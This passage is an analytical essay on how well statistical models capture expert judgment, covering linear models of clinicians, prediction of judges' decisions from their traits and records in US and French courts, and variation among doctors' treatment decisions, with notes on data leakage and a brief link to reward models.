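The random formulas are as consistent as the fitted ones, so the experiment is compatible with the consistency explanation. But it undermines the claim that the fitted weights also contain the expert's insight. If they did, they should have regularly beaten random weights by a clear margin, but they had a clear advantage only on the ellipse task.

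Random weights do well because changing the weights in a sum usually changes its ranking of cases very little. For example, if two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and on the same scale, a formula that counts X twice as much as Y makes predictions that correlate at 0.80 with those of a formula that counts Y twice as much as X. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the predictions correlate at 0.93.

Dawes regards choosing the cues and their directions, which takes knowledge, as the expert's real contribution. His best example is a study by Einhorn, in which pathologists coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had essentially no correlation with how long they survived. But a regression on the features the pathologists had coded did predict survival. The pathologists could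 recognise what mattered on a slide but could not combine it into a useful rating. A formula fitted to their ratings would not have helped, because removing inconsistency only helps if the underlying policy has some validity. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the formula's advantage in this task at −0.01.

### Matching the judgments without matching the reasoning

A formula can predict an expert's judgments well even if the expert never computes anything like a weighted sum. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", meaning they reproduce the results of a mental process without describing the process. In 1972, Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit almost any data too easily.

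In the example with X and Y, suppose X is the originality of a research proposal, Y is its feasibility, and a reviewer counts originality twice as much. A model that counts feasibility twice as much instead would still correlate at 0.93 with her scores if original proposals also tended to be feasible. But when she had to choose between an original proposal that is unlikely to work and a feasible but unoriginal one, the model could easily pick the one she would reject.

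More proposals of the same kind would reduce random error in the weights, but proposals on which the two qualities conflict would show her priorities much faster. The balanced case cards in the 1981 survey of federal judges included conflicts of this kind, which ordinary case files rarely contain.

Other departures from a weighted sum are harder to detect. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that people may switch between cues that carry similar information from one case to the next. A regression gives each person a single set of weights for all cases, so it can't represent the switching. In the regression, the switching lowers R_s and is indistinguishable from carelessness.

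### When there is no criterion

Goldberg meant his method for situations in which nobody has data on the outcome being predicted. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates the risk that callers will kill themselves but rarely learns what happened to them. He reasoned that if formulas beat clinicians where researchers can check, they probably do so in these situations too.

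That inference is fair for suicide risk, because each caller does or doesn't attempt suicide whether or not the psychologist finds out. It doesn't extend to value judgments, which have no criterion, so r_a, R_e, G and C are undefined. Only R_s, the fit between the formula and the expert, is still defined. A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons measures the same kind of fit.

Some studies use another person's judgment as the criterion. Kaufmann and Wittmann found four tasks with such a subjective criterion. In one, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and researchers compared their ratings with a single physician's. The formula's average advantage across the four tasks was 0.03. On a question of values, such a result would show only that the formula agreed with another person slightly more than the expert did.

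A formula represents an expert's stable view better than her own latest judgment does whenever R_s, measured on new cases, is greater than the reliability of her judgments. This follows from the correction for attenuation in the previous section. With a reliability of 0.64, for example, a formula with an R_s of 0.70 correlates at 0.88 with her stable view, compared with 0.80 for one of her own judgments. According to Goldberg, the R_s of linear formulas for clinicians is typically about equal to the clinicians' reliability, so a formula represents a clinician's stable view about as well as one new judgment does.

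A formula can match an expert's stable view and still be wrong, because that view may include a mistake or prejudice that she repeats every time. We can't separate such errors from her values just by measuring how well the formula fits her judgments. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

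The success of equal weights doesn't carry over to value judgments either, although one of Dawes's examples might suggest that it does. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents said the new bullets caused far worse injuries. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each aim: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The city adopted a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people.

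That bullet had more stopping power than the old one and did less harm, so preferring it required no weights. But for eight of the available bullets, no alternative was better on both measures, so choosing among those eight did require weights. The ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost the same, so giving all three aims equal weight counted harm about twice as heavily as stopping an attacker. Many people would defend that priority, but an officer facing an armed suspect might not, and no data on bullets could settle their disagreement.

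## Predicting judges from their traits and their records

Fitting a formula to an expert's policy requires many of that expert's past judgments. For a newly appointed judge, a model can use only traits such as party, gender, race, age and career. US courts are a good place to compare how well traits and records predict decisions, because judges' names, biographies and rulings are public.

### Which traits predict decisions

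In the United States, a judge's ideology or party predicts decisions much better than race or gender does. Race and gender correlate with ideology, so some of the difference between male and female judges' decisions is due to ideology.

*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviewed research on lower courts and found no widespread, consistent differences between judges of different backgrounds. Male and female judges convict at similar rates, for example. Differences appear mainly when the case concerns the trait. Female appeals judges favoured plaintiffs in employment discrimination cases more than male ones did, but the same judges showed no gender difference in obscenity or search-and-seizure cases. Black federal judges were twice as likely as other judges to find a violation of minority voting rights.

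A trait that matters only in certain cases predicts pattern differences rather than level differences. A model that adds a fixed amount for each female judge would miss most of the effect of gender, because that effect depends on what the case is about.

The effect of party also depends on the court. The link between ideology and votes is strongest at the Supreme Court, and the evidence on trial judges is more mixed. In one study that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, Republican and Democratic trial judges decided cases alike, but the politics of the appeals judges who could reverse them influenced both groups.

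Even a large difference between groups of judges may not improve a model's accuracy. In one set of racial harassment cases, plaintiffs won 42 percent of the time before black judges and 21 percent before white judges. Plaintiffs usually lost before both groups, so the best guess is a loss whatever the judge's race, even though the estimated chance of a win is twice as high before a black judge. Percent correct therefore understates how informative judges' traits are whenever one outcome dominates.

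Career history added little to predictions of sentencing in the 1981 survey of federal judges, but it does predict asylum decisions. US immigration judges, who work for the executive branch, decide whether people who fear persecution abroad may stay. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) summarises the main findings. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that women granted asylum at a rate 44 percent higher than men. If men granted 30 percent of claims, for example, women would grant about 43 percent. Judges who had worked for an immigration law firm or a nonprofit, or had taught law full-time, were also more likely to grant asylum. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, adjusted for the court and the type of case and also found that women were more likely to grant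 asylum, as were judges with more than three and a half years of experience as immigration judges.

These findings don't show that a career changes how someone judges, because people may choose to defend immigrants based on views they already hold. The career would then reflect attitudes that nobody measured. The evidence on former prosecutors is less consistent. Most studies in Rachlinski and Wistrich's review found that they were somewhat more likely to rule against defendants, but one found no relationship.

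Immigration judges' biographies also seem to explain little of the variation among them. Raman and colleagues tried to predict how often each judge agreed with colleagues on similar cases, using the other variables in their data, including gender, education and work history. Their model explained about 5 percent of the variation. They fitted it to only 5,000 of nearly six million rows, so a better model might explain more.

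### Forecasting the Supreme Court

*Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. Both predicted every argued case before oral argument. The model treated decisions largely as a product of politics and case facts, according to Epstein in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*. The experts were appellate lawyers and legal scholars who predicted cases in their own fields. The model correctly predicted 75 percent of the outcomes and the experts 59 percent.

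The experts did about as well as the model on individual votes, with both right about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy on votes doesn't determine accuracy on winners, because one wrong vote can reverse the predicted outcome of a five-to-four case, but a forecaster can get several votes wrong in a unanimous case and still name the winner.

The Court usually takes a case in order to reverse the lower court, so always guessing reversal is a strong baseline. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, report that the Court reversed in 63 percent of cases over 35 recent terms. In a typical term, this rule would have done better than the experts. The model's advantage over the rule is less certain than its advantage over the experts, because the Court decided fewer than 90 cases a term in those years, which gives a score of 75 percent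 a margin of error of about nine points or more.

The model in the contest also depended on the same nine justices sitting together, as they did from 1994 to 2005. Katz and colleagues built a model that could handle changes in membership and tested it on decisions from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. Before each term, they updated the model using only data from earlier terms.

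The inputs about the case included the legal issue, the types of parties, the court the case came from and whether that court's decision was liberal or conservative. Those about the justice included the justice's identity and summaries of past votes, such as how often the justice had voted to reverse, dissented or taken the liberal side. Another input measured how far the lower court's decision was from the justice's usual political direction.

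Katz and colleagues compared the model with a rule that predicts the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. They chose ten because that length was nearly the most accurate on the same data, which gives the rule a slight advantage.

| | Model (% correct) | Ten-term rule (% correct) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 70.2 | 67.5 | one-twelfth |
| Justices' votes | 71.9 | 66.2 | one-sixth |

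The improvement on votes may be smaller than it appears in the table. Katz and colleagues also report the model's success rate separately for votes to reverse and all other votes, and these rates combine to about 70 percent, not 71.9. That would reduce the advantage from nearly six percentage points to about four. The model also did worse relative to the simple rules after 2005, when John Roberts became chief justice.

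Katz and colleagues do not report how much of their model's accuracy comes from information about the justice and how much from information about the case. But most of the model's information about a justice's ideology comes from earlier votes. The same is true of Martin–Quinn scores, a standard measure of justices' ideology. "Ideology" in a Supreme Court model therefore often summarizes a justice's voting record and could not have been measured before the justice took office.

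Newer models learn from legal texts as well as coded variables. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court material so that it would learn the preferences of the sitting justices. In the term that began in October 2024, it correctly predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases. According to Stiglitz, crowds of human forecasters had consistently beaten algorithms until then. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, reports that one crowd, the players of a public prediction game, correctly predicted 81 percent of cases. The two scores come from different terms, so the one-point difference is weak evidence about which method is better. Both are well above the baseline of always picking the side that brings the appeal, which wins about 66 percent of the time or more, according to Legalytics.

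### Predicting a justice from a profile

A language model may have read how a famous judge voted in a famous case, so a correct answer can come from memory. In October 2026, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tried to reduce this problem by withholding the judge's name. Their benchmark, LePhilBench, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads opinions the justice wrote before the case in question. It marks where each one stands on fourteen issues, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, and whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed.
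2. The marks are −1 for one side, +1 for the other and 0 for unclear. Averaging the marks that take a side gives a profile of fourteen numbers.
3. The model receives the profile, the facts of a new case and a yes-or-no legal question, and predicts the justice's answer. The prompt leaves out the justice's name and whether the justice was in the majority.

The test set has 110 cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent. The two judges who wrote them answered the legal question in opposite ways. Without a profile, the model gets the same prompt for both judges, so its answer is right for one and wrong for the other. Baseline accuracy is therefore exactly 50 percent.

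| | Author of Court's opinion (% correct) | Author of dissent (% correct) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, average of ten models | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| With profile, average of ten models | 82.9 | 40.6 | 61.7 |
| With profile, best model (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 89.1 | 53.3 | 71.2 |

The models leaned strongly towards the winning side. In the first row, with no information about the justice, they gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time. Always choosing the more common of "yes" and "no" would have matched the Court only 57 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. That seems right, because the Court decided all these cases by June 2025 and the models came out in 2026. Stiglitz's model, which had to forecast, reached only 82 percent even with the easier unanimous cases included.

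Recalling a case's outcome can't by itself explain the gain from 50 to 62 percent, because giving the Court's answer for both authors is right for one and wrong for the other, so the profile did carry information. With it, the models gave the Court's answer for 83 percent of the justices who wrote for the Court and 59 percent of those who dissented, which means the average model was still wrong about most dissenters. Recall of the outcome may have outweighed the profile, in which case the test understates how much a profile could help with a case the model has never seen.

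There is also a risk in the other direction, because the profiles belong to only eleven justices. A model might recognise a justice from the combination of views in a profile and then recall that justice's vote. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing with unfamiliar cases and altered profiles.

The results also do not show whether the profile helps by capturing legal philosophy or ordinary politics. When the issue of whether law should favour limited or active government was removed from the fourteen, the average gain fell only from 12 points to 10. But several of the remaining issues, such as whether constitutional meaning evolves, also divide conservative justices from liberal ones. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the full profile predicts better than a single left–right score. The labels are also rough, since pairs of law-trained annotators who marked the test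 opinions agreed on only 69 percent of them.

Zheng and colleagues included only cases with a dissent, and tested only the justices who wrote the opposing opinions. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* reports that 42 percent of cases in the 2024–25 term were unanimous, twice the 21 percent that an AI model given the briefs had predicted. Knowing who the justice is can't help in a unanimous case, because all the justices vote the same way. LePhilBench measures how well a profile separates two justices who disagreed, so its 62 percent isn't comparable with the 72 percent of votes that Katz and colleagues report predicting correctly across all cases.

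### Asylum judges in the same court

Immigration judges differ from each other far more than Supreme Court justices do in most cases. TRAC, a nonprofit research group, publishes each judge's record. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), one judge in San Francisco granted 97.1 percent of asylum claims over about six years, while another granted 4.8 percent. In New York, grant rates ranged from 2.6 to 92.4 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest grant rates was also more than 84 percentage points in Boston, Sacramento and Arlington.

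If the two San Francisco judges had equal caseloads, someone knowing only which judge had a case could predict the decision correctly 96 percent of the time by guessing that judge's usual decision. A rule that ignored the judge would be right about half the time. These are the two most extreme judges in the court, and knowing the name of a judge near the average would help much less.

The ranges are too wide to be chance. Even with only 100 decisions, chance would rarely move a judge's grant rate by more than ten points. But they are raw rates, and they do not control for:

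- **The applicants.** Nationality affects the strength of a claim, and applicants with lawyers do much better. In Raman and colleagues' data, 26 percent of those with a lawyer won asylum and 3 percent of those without.
- **The docket.** Some judges hear more cases of people in detention, who are less likely to have a lawyer.
- **The period.** A judge who left in 2022 and one who arrived in 2024 worked under different policies, and their averages cover different years.

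Random assignment within a court would remove many of these differences. Raman and colleagues assume that courts assign cases this way, but some may not. Zambrano describes a study of asylum decisions in which Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta found that judges with low grant rates heard a disproportionate share of claims from vulnerable groups. The ranges are still strong evidence that the judge matters, but they don't show how much of a 92-point gap would remain if both judges heard the same claims.

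### The claim that 58.54 percent is explained

Raman and colleagues analysed nearly six million immigration court proceedings and report that political climate and differences between judges explain 58.54 percent of the variability in asylum decisions. They conclude that outcomes depend mostly on these factors, not on the merits of the case. But they had no data on the merits, such as the grounds for a claim or the arguments on each side, so their analysis cannot show that the merits matter less.

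The 58.54 percent is also an unreliable measure of politics and judges alone. It depends mainly on what Raman and colleagues call a partisanship score. For each decision, they found cases with the same nationality, court and five-year period that judges had decided under a president of another party or in a state with a different political leaning. The score is the share of those cases that had the opposite result. They then used the score to predict that same decision.

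Suppose politics has no effect, and judges grant 10 percent of claims from a certain country under every president. Each denial scores 0.10, because 10 percent of the comparable cases were grants, and each grant scores 0.90. A model could infer every decision from its score, so it would appear to explain all the variability even though politics explained none of it.

This is leakage, meaning that information about the answer is in the inputs. Raman and colleagues acknowledge it as a significant caveat, but still treat the percentage as evidence of political influence. Their score for each judge, which averages how often the judge's own colleagues agreed with that judge, has much less leakage because it is the same for all the judge's cases. A model using only this score was right 87.0 percent of the time, slightly worse than always predicting denial (87.1 percent).

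That result doesn't show that the judge is unimportant either. The score measures agreement with colleagues, which reflects leniency only indirectly. Because grants were rare, a judge could be three times as generous as average and still deny most claims, so denial would remain the best guess. A better test would measure how much each judge's grant rate in earlier cases improves the predictions of a model that already has the evidence in the file.

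### When the record goes out of date

A judge's record predicts future decisions only if the judge and the conditions stay roughly the same. Both changed in US asylum cases, where the national grant rate fell from 38.2 percent in August 2024 to 19.2 percent a year later. By June 2026 it was 5.5 percent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026).

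One reason is that many of the judges were new. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs, equal to 38 percent of those employed at the end of fiscal 2024. Of the 743 who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 43 percent had served before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. A model built on individual records would have had no records for many of the others, so it would have had to rely on their traits or on the average of the judges they replaced.

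Denial rates also changed among judges who stayed. TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the average increase was 33 percentage points. If a judge granted 60 percent of claims in 2021 and her denial rate then rose by 33 points, predicting a grant every time would have been right for 60 percent of her cases in 2021 but only 27 percent in 2026.

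Giving recent decisions more weight helps when change is gradual. In LePhilBench, profiles weighted this way were slightly better on average than unweighted ones. For the Supreme Court, Katz and colleagues found that their simple rule worked best with about ten terms of history. But ten years of asylum decisions would have been a poor guide to decisions in June 2026, because most of the fall had happened in under two years.

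Overall accuracy could hide this failure. Judges now deny nearly every claim, so a model could score higher in 2026 than in 2024 even if we learned less from it about any particular judge.

The records also don't show whether the judges' own views changed. TRAC notes that denial rates depend on judicial philosophy as well as immigration policy, the mix of cases and other things outside a judge's control. Judges who saw colleagues lose their jobs may have felt pressure too. A model trained on their earlier decisions learned how they decided under earlier conditions, which is not the same as what they value.

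### Models of single judges in French custody cases

A judge's name can also predict decisions for reasons unrelated to the judge. In a study that Zambrano describes, Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65 percent accuracy from the surnames of the judges on each case. But the judge elected for the country being sued normally sits on the case, so the surnames also reveal the country.

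Zambrano tested the effect of identity more directly, using 18,937 rulings by French appeals courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors for judges to consider but doesn't rank or weight them, which leaves judges room to differ. The courts placed the child with the mother in 67 percent of the rulings, with the father in 22 percent, and with both in the rest.

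Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges with more than 300 rulings, and one general model on the 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. The inputs included what each parent asked for, the child's wishes, any history of abuse, and practical matters such as housing and distance from school. The general model had about 15 to 39 times as much data as the single-judge models. (Zambrano's abstract says 20 to 100 times, but the counts of rulings give the lower figures.)

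The study reports F1 scores. The F1 score for an outcome combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are right with the share of actual instances that the model finds. Zambrano averaged the scores for the three outcomes with equal weight. A model that always predicted the mother would be right 67 percent of the time but would have an average F1 of 27, because it would never find the other two outcomes.

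The main result is a best F1 of 92.85 for a single-judge model and 82.63 for the general model. These scores come from different algorithms and different test rulings, and the 92.85 is based on only 63 rulings, seven of which gave shared custody. In a second run with the same algorithm but a different balance of outcomes in the training data, that judge's model scored 86.54. The general model scored 88.59 on the same 63 rulings.

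Averages over all 13 judges are more informative. The table gives them for Zambrano's second run, with the three algorithms he used.

| Algorithm | Each judge's own model | General model on the same rulings | General model on its own test rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 81.7 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Support vector classifier | 83.3 | 77.5 | 81.4 |

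A judge's own model scored three to six points higher on average than the general model, and it did better in 31 of the 39 comparisons. The facts of the case mattered more. In a separate test, the general random forest's score fell by about 18 points when Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from its inputs.

Even the gain of three to six points may be an overestimate, because many of the children are siblings. Judges rule on each child separately, so the 18,937 rulings come from only 10,306 cases. Zambrano held back 20 percent of each group of rulings for testing and describes no step to put siblings in the same set. If he split the rulings at random, a child in the test data with one sibling would have an 80 percent chance of having that sibling in the training data. Siblings have the same parents, and judges usually keep them together, so a model could do well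 by matching a child to a sibling in the training data.

This leakage would help a judge's own model but not the general model, which never trained on that judge's cases, so it would inflate the difference that Zambrano wanted to measure. The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. The general model scored three to four points higher on test rulings from its own pool, where siblings could also overlap, than on those of the 13 judges. Siblings may not be the whole reason, because the pool's training and test data also share judges and courts. But even though the general model doesn't represent any single judge, its advantage on its own pool is nearly as large as the one Zambrano attributes to judicial identity.

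Local practice may explain some of the rest. Five of the 13 judges shared a city, Caen or Lyon, with at least one of the others. On these five judges' rulings, random forests trained on the same judge averaged 86.2, those trained on another judge from the same city 82.3, and those trained on judges from elsewhere 78.8. The same-city average comes from only twelve pairings of a model with a colleague's rulings, but the difference suggests that a model trained on one judge partly learns how the court handles custody, or what kinds of families live nearby.

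Another reason for doubt is that a language model extracted the facts from the rulings, which judges write after reaching a decision. A judge who has decided for the mother may describe the father as less involved. Zambrano did not give the prediction models the full text because its wording can reveal the result. For example, models of France's highest civil court have reached 98.6 percent accuracy, probably because the phrase that introduces the appellant's argument differs between successful and unsuccessful appeals. Reducing each ruling to a list of facts removes such clues, but the list still depends on which facts the judge chose to mention. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against human labels, but not the extracted facts.

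Researchers could answer some of these doubts by keeping each family entirely in either the training set or the test set, training on earlier years and testing on later ones, and comparing judges within one court. The first change would be the easiest.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Publishing such models under the judges' real names would be a crime in France. Since March 2019, French law has banned reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine.

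Zambrano complied by replacing each name with a random seven-letter French word and processing names separately from outcomes, so that nobody linked a real judge to a ruling. The 13 judges appear under names such as Anatole and Orillon. Researchers can still study how much judges differ this way, but a parent can't look up the judge in their own case.

TRAC's reports name each immigration judge and compare their denial rates, a practice the French law forbids. The reports help lawyers predict decisions, and they let the public see that one judge in a San Francisco court granted 97 percent of claims while another in the same court granted 5 percent. A ban on using names protects judges from pressure over their records, but it makes such disparities harder to trace to the people responsible.

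## Doctors as decision-makers and as graders of AI answers

Doctors can treat similar patients as differently as asylum judges treat similar claims. Across published groups of patients who died in intensive care, the share whose doctors had first withdrawn life-sustaining treatment ranges from 0 to 84 percent, according to *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*. But unlike an asylum decision, a decision to withdraw treatment should depend partly on what the person wants, so a doctor who rarely withdraws it may simply have patients who want to continue.

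### The doctor's share of treatment decisions

Doctors' influence is easier to separate from patients' in intensive care, because patients usually get whichever specialist (intensivist) is on duty and can't seek out a doctor who shares their views (Yadav, Josephs and colleagues, 2019, *What's behind the white coat*). *Physician-attributable Differences in ICU Costs* examined one urban unit, adjusting for patients' illnesses and any limits already placed on life support. Daily discretionary costs differed by up to 43 percent depending on which intensivist was in charge, and only the type or severity of the acute illness explained more of the variation than the intensivist's identity did.

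Researchers can also give doctors written cases, so that real patients can't affect the result. In *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, Swedish primary care doctors stated how likely they were to provide care that does patients little good. A request from the patient raised that likelihood by about 14 percentage points, and differences between doctors' averages made up 23 percent of the variance.

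Two studies of medical records give comparable shares. *Patient and physician factors associated with Oncotype DX and adjuvant chemotherapy utilization* covers breast cancer patients who had a genomic test that helps decide whether chemotherapy is worthwhile. *Applying an implementation science lens to understand physician-level variation* covers 44,371 hospital patients treated by 204 doctors.

| Decision or outcome | Doctor's share of variance (%) |
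|---|---|
| Stated likelihood of providing low-value care | 23 |
| Chemotherapy, all tested patients | 18 |
| Chemotherapy, patients with a low score | 33 |
| Length of hospital stay | 7.4 |
| Length of hospital stay, adjusted for patient characteristics | 5.1 |

The doctor's identity mattered most for patients with low scores, which suggest that chemotherapy would add little. But cancer patients can choose their doctors, so some of the 33 percent may reflect patients who wanted chemotherapy anyway.

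These shares measure level differences, not pattern differences. They are fractions of the total variance, most of which comes from differences between patients, so even a small share can reflect large practical differences between doctors. Doctors accounted for only 7.4 percent of the variance in length of stay, but the average stay under a doctor near the top of the range was 50 to 108 hours longer than under one near the bottom, depending on the hospital.

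### Doctors' beliefs and regional spending

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, spends nearly twice as much per person in some regions as in others, after adjusting for prices. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) asked whether doctors' or patients' views explain the difference. They compared survey answers from cardiologists, primary care doctors and Medicare patients with spending in 74 regions.

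The doctors read about patients with severe heart failure who were already on the best available medication. One was 85 and could not have surgery to restore blood flow to the heart. Guidelines recommended discussing palliative care, which aims at comfort, and advised against further invasive treatment. Cutler and colleagues called doctors who would usually recommend intensive treatment anyway "cowboys", and those who would usually discuss palliative care "comforters". About a quarter of the doctors were cowboys, 37 percent were comforters, and a few were both. The doctors also said how often they would see a stable patient for routine follow-up.

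The doctors' answers explained 62 percent of the variation between regions in spending on patients' last two years of life. Patients' stated preferences about tests, referrals, ventilators and comfort care explained 20 percent on their own. Together, the two explained 66 percent, only four percentage points more than the doctors' answers alone.

This probably understates the effect of patients' wishes somewhat. On average, only about 20 patients answered per region, and their answers about hypothetical choices may predict behaviour less accurately than doctors' answers about work they do every week. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no strong link between patients' preferences and spending even in regions with more patient responses.

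The 62 percent also applies only to regional averages, which smooth out most of the differences between patients. The same survey answers predict spending on individual patients poorly. In a separate analysis of 560,392 heart attack patients, the doctors' answers, the patients' illnesses and their demographic characteristics together explained only 7 percent of the variation in spending over the following year.

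Cutler and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of end-of-life spending in these regions reflects doctors' beliefs that neither patients' preferences nor clinical evidence supports. The figure is how much spending would fall if no doctors were cowboys, all were comforters, and all followed the guidelines on follow-up visits. They call the calculation conjectural, and it assumes that the link between survey answers and spending is causal.

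### How much traits explain

Cutler and colleagues also tried to predict which doctors were cowboys or comforters from their age, gender, specialty, type of practice, sources of payment, and whether they said they responded to pressure from patients or colleagues. Together, these factors explained 6 percent of the variation in who was a cowboy, 4 percent in who was a comforter, and 16 percent in who recommended frequent follow-up. The figure for follow-up was higher mainly because cardiologists were about 22 percentage points more likely than primary care doctors to recommend it. Doctors 20 years older were about 6 points more likely to be cowboys, and those who practised alone or with one partner were 10 to 17 points more likely than those in larger organisations.

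Cutler and colleagues interpret the unexplained part as differences in belief. Some of it must be, but it also includes unmeasured traits and any inconsistency in the doctors' answers. Scores like these are usually low for yes-or-no outcomes.

Religion has a less consistent effect than age or specialty. *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support* found that Catholic and Jewish doctors were less willing to withdraw it and younger doctors were more willing. But as predictors of how often doctors said they had actually done so, it lists youth, specialist training, time in clinical practice and contact with intensive care patients, but not religion. The review *Physicians' attitudes and experiences about withholding/withdrawing life-sustaining treatments in pediatrics* includes two surveys in which religious belief had no significant overall influence.

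Doctors in the same specialty can differ widely in their judgments. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients* compared intensivists with general internists in a Canadian hospital network. The two groups predicted patients' outcomes about equally well, but doctors within each group agreed poorly with one another. Experience may matter more than specialty. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, describes a survey in which doctors who had worked in rehabilitation more often expected a good recovery and chose to continue treatment. They may have seen patients recover after leaving other doctors' care, or they may have chosen rehabilitation because they were already optimistic.

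Some traits affect how doctors weigh a particular fact. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* reports a model of doctors' choices to continue or withdraw treatment at two Dutch hospitals. The hospitals did not differ significantly, but doctors still training in intensive care gave more weight to a patient's frailty than the intensivists did.

Doctors' psychological traits might predict their decisions better than age or religion does. Yadav and colleagues surveyed 20 intensivists and found that they varied considerably in optimism, fear of death, discomfort with uncertainty and the care they would want for themselves, but did not measure how these doctors treated patients. They compared six traits with six measures of how accurately the doctors had predicted patients' outcomes. Two of the 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about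 what chance would produce.

A doctor's past decisions are more informative. *Physician Characteristics Strongly Predict Patient Enrollment In Hospice* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2015) studied Medicare patients who died with cancers that had a poor prognosis. The share of a doctor's patients who entered hospice care strongly predicted whether a given patient would, and had a larger effect than the patient's age, sex, race or other illnesses. As with judges, this record may also reflect things other than the doctor's views, such as which patients choose that doctor or which hospices are nearby.

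In interviews for *Physician-related variability in end-of-life decisions* (Block and Nordenskjöld Syrous, 2020), 19 Swedish intensive care specialists attributed much of the variation to values. They said that an outcome one doctor found acceptable might be unacceptable to another. Several also thought that socially marginalised patients, especially drug users, might be more likely to have their treatment limited. That would be a bias if a patient's social position should not affect care. A model trained on these doctors' decisions could learn both their views on acceptable outcomes and this tendency.

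### Separating skill from preference

When two doctors make different decisions, one may be better at recognising illness, or they may disagree about which mistakes are worse. Economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu separated these explanations in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), a study of radiologists diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays at US veterans' hospitals.

Every radiologist has some threshold of suspicion for diagnosing pneumonia. Someone who worries more about missing an illness than about treating a healthy person will set a low threshold. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Suppose three radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia:

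| | Patients diagnosed | Sick patients found | False alarms | Sick patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 90 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Radiologist B | 120 | 47 | 73 | 3 |
| Radiologist C | 120 | 40 | 80 | 10 |

A and B may be equally skilled. B accepts 28 more false alarms to find two more sick patients, and whether that is worthwhile is a value judgment. C has more false alarms than A and also misses more sick patients. A different threshold alone can't explain this, so C is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

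In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it, as C does. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when the radiologist did not diagnose pneumonia but the patient was diagnosed with it within the next ten days. They relied on patients being assigned to radiologists more or less at random within a hospital, so each radiologist should see about the same proportion of sick patients. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

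Skill can also affect the threshold. A radiologist who often can't tell whether a patient is ill, and who thinks a missed case is worse than a false alarm, has good reason to diagnose more people. A high diagnosis rate might therefore look like a strong preference for caution when it is partly a response to limited skill.

The method needs a criterion because the table's last three columns depend on knowing who was sick. Without those columns, B and C have identical records. Cutler and colleagues could make a similar check on the cowboys. If these doctors treated aggressively because they were especially skilled, their patients would survive more often. Heart attack patients in regions with more cowboys had higher costs but were not detectably more likely to survive.

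Decisions to withdraw life support rarely allow this kind of check. Patients usually die after treatment stops, which seems to confirm a doctor's poor prognosis even if the patient would have recovered. And no later event can show how much disability makes survival not worth pursuing. Doctors who grade AI answers may also differ in knowledge or in values, and no one can tell which from their grades alone.

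### Physicians grading AI answers

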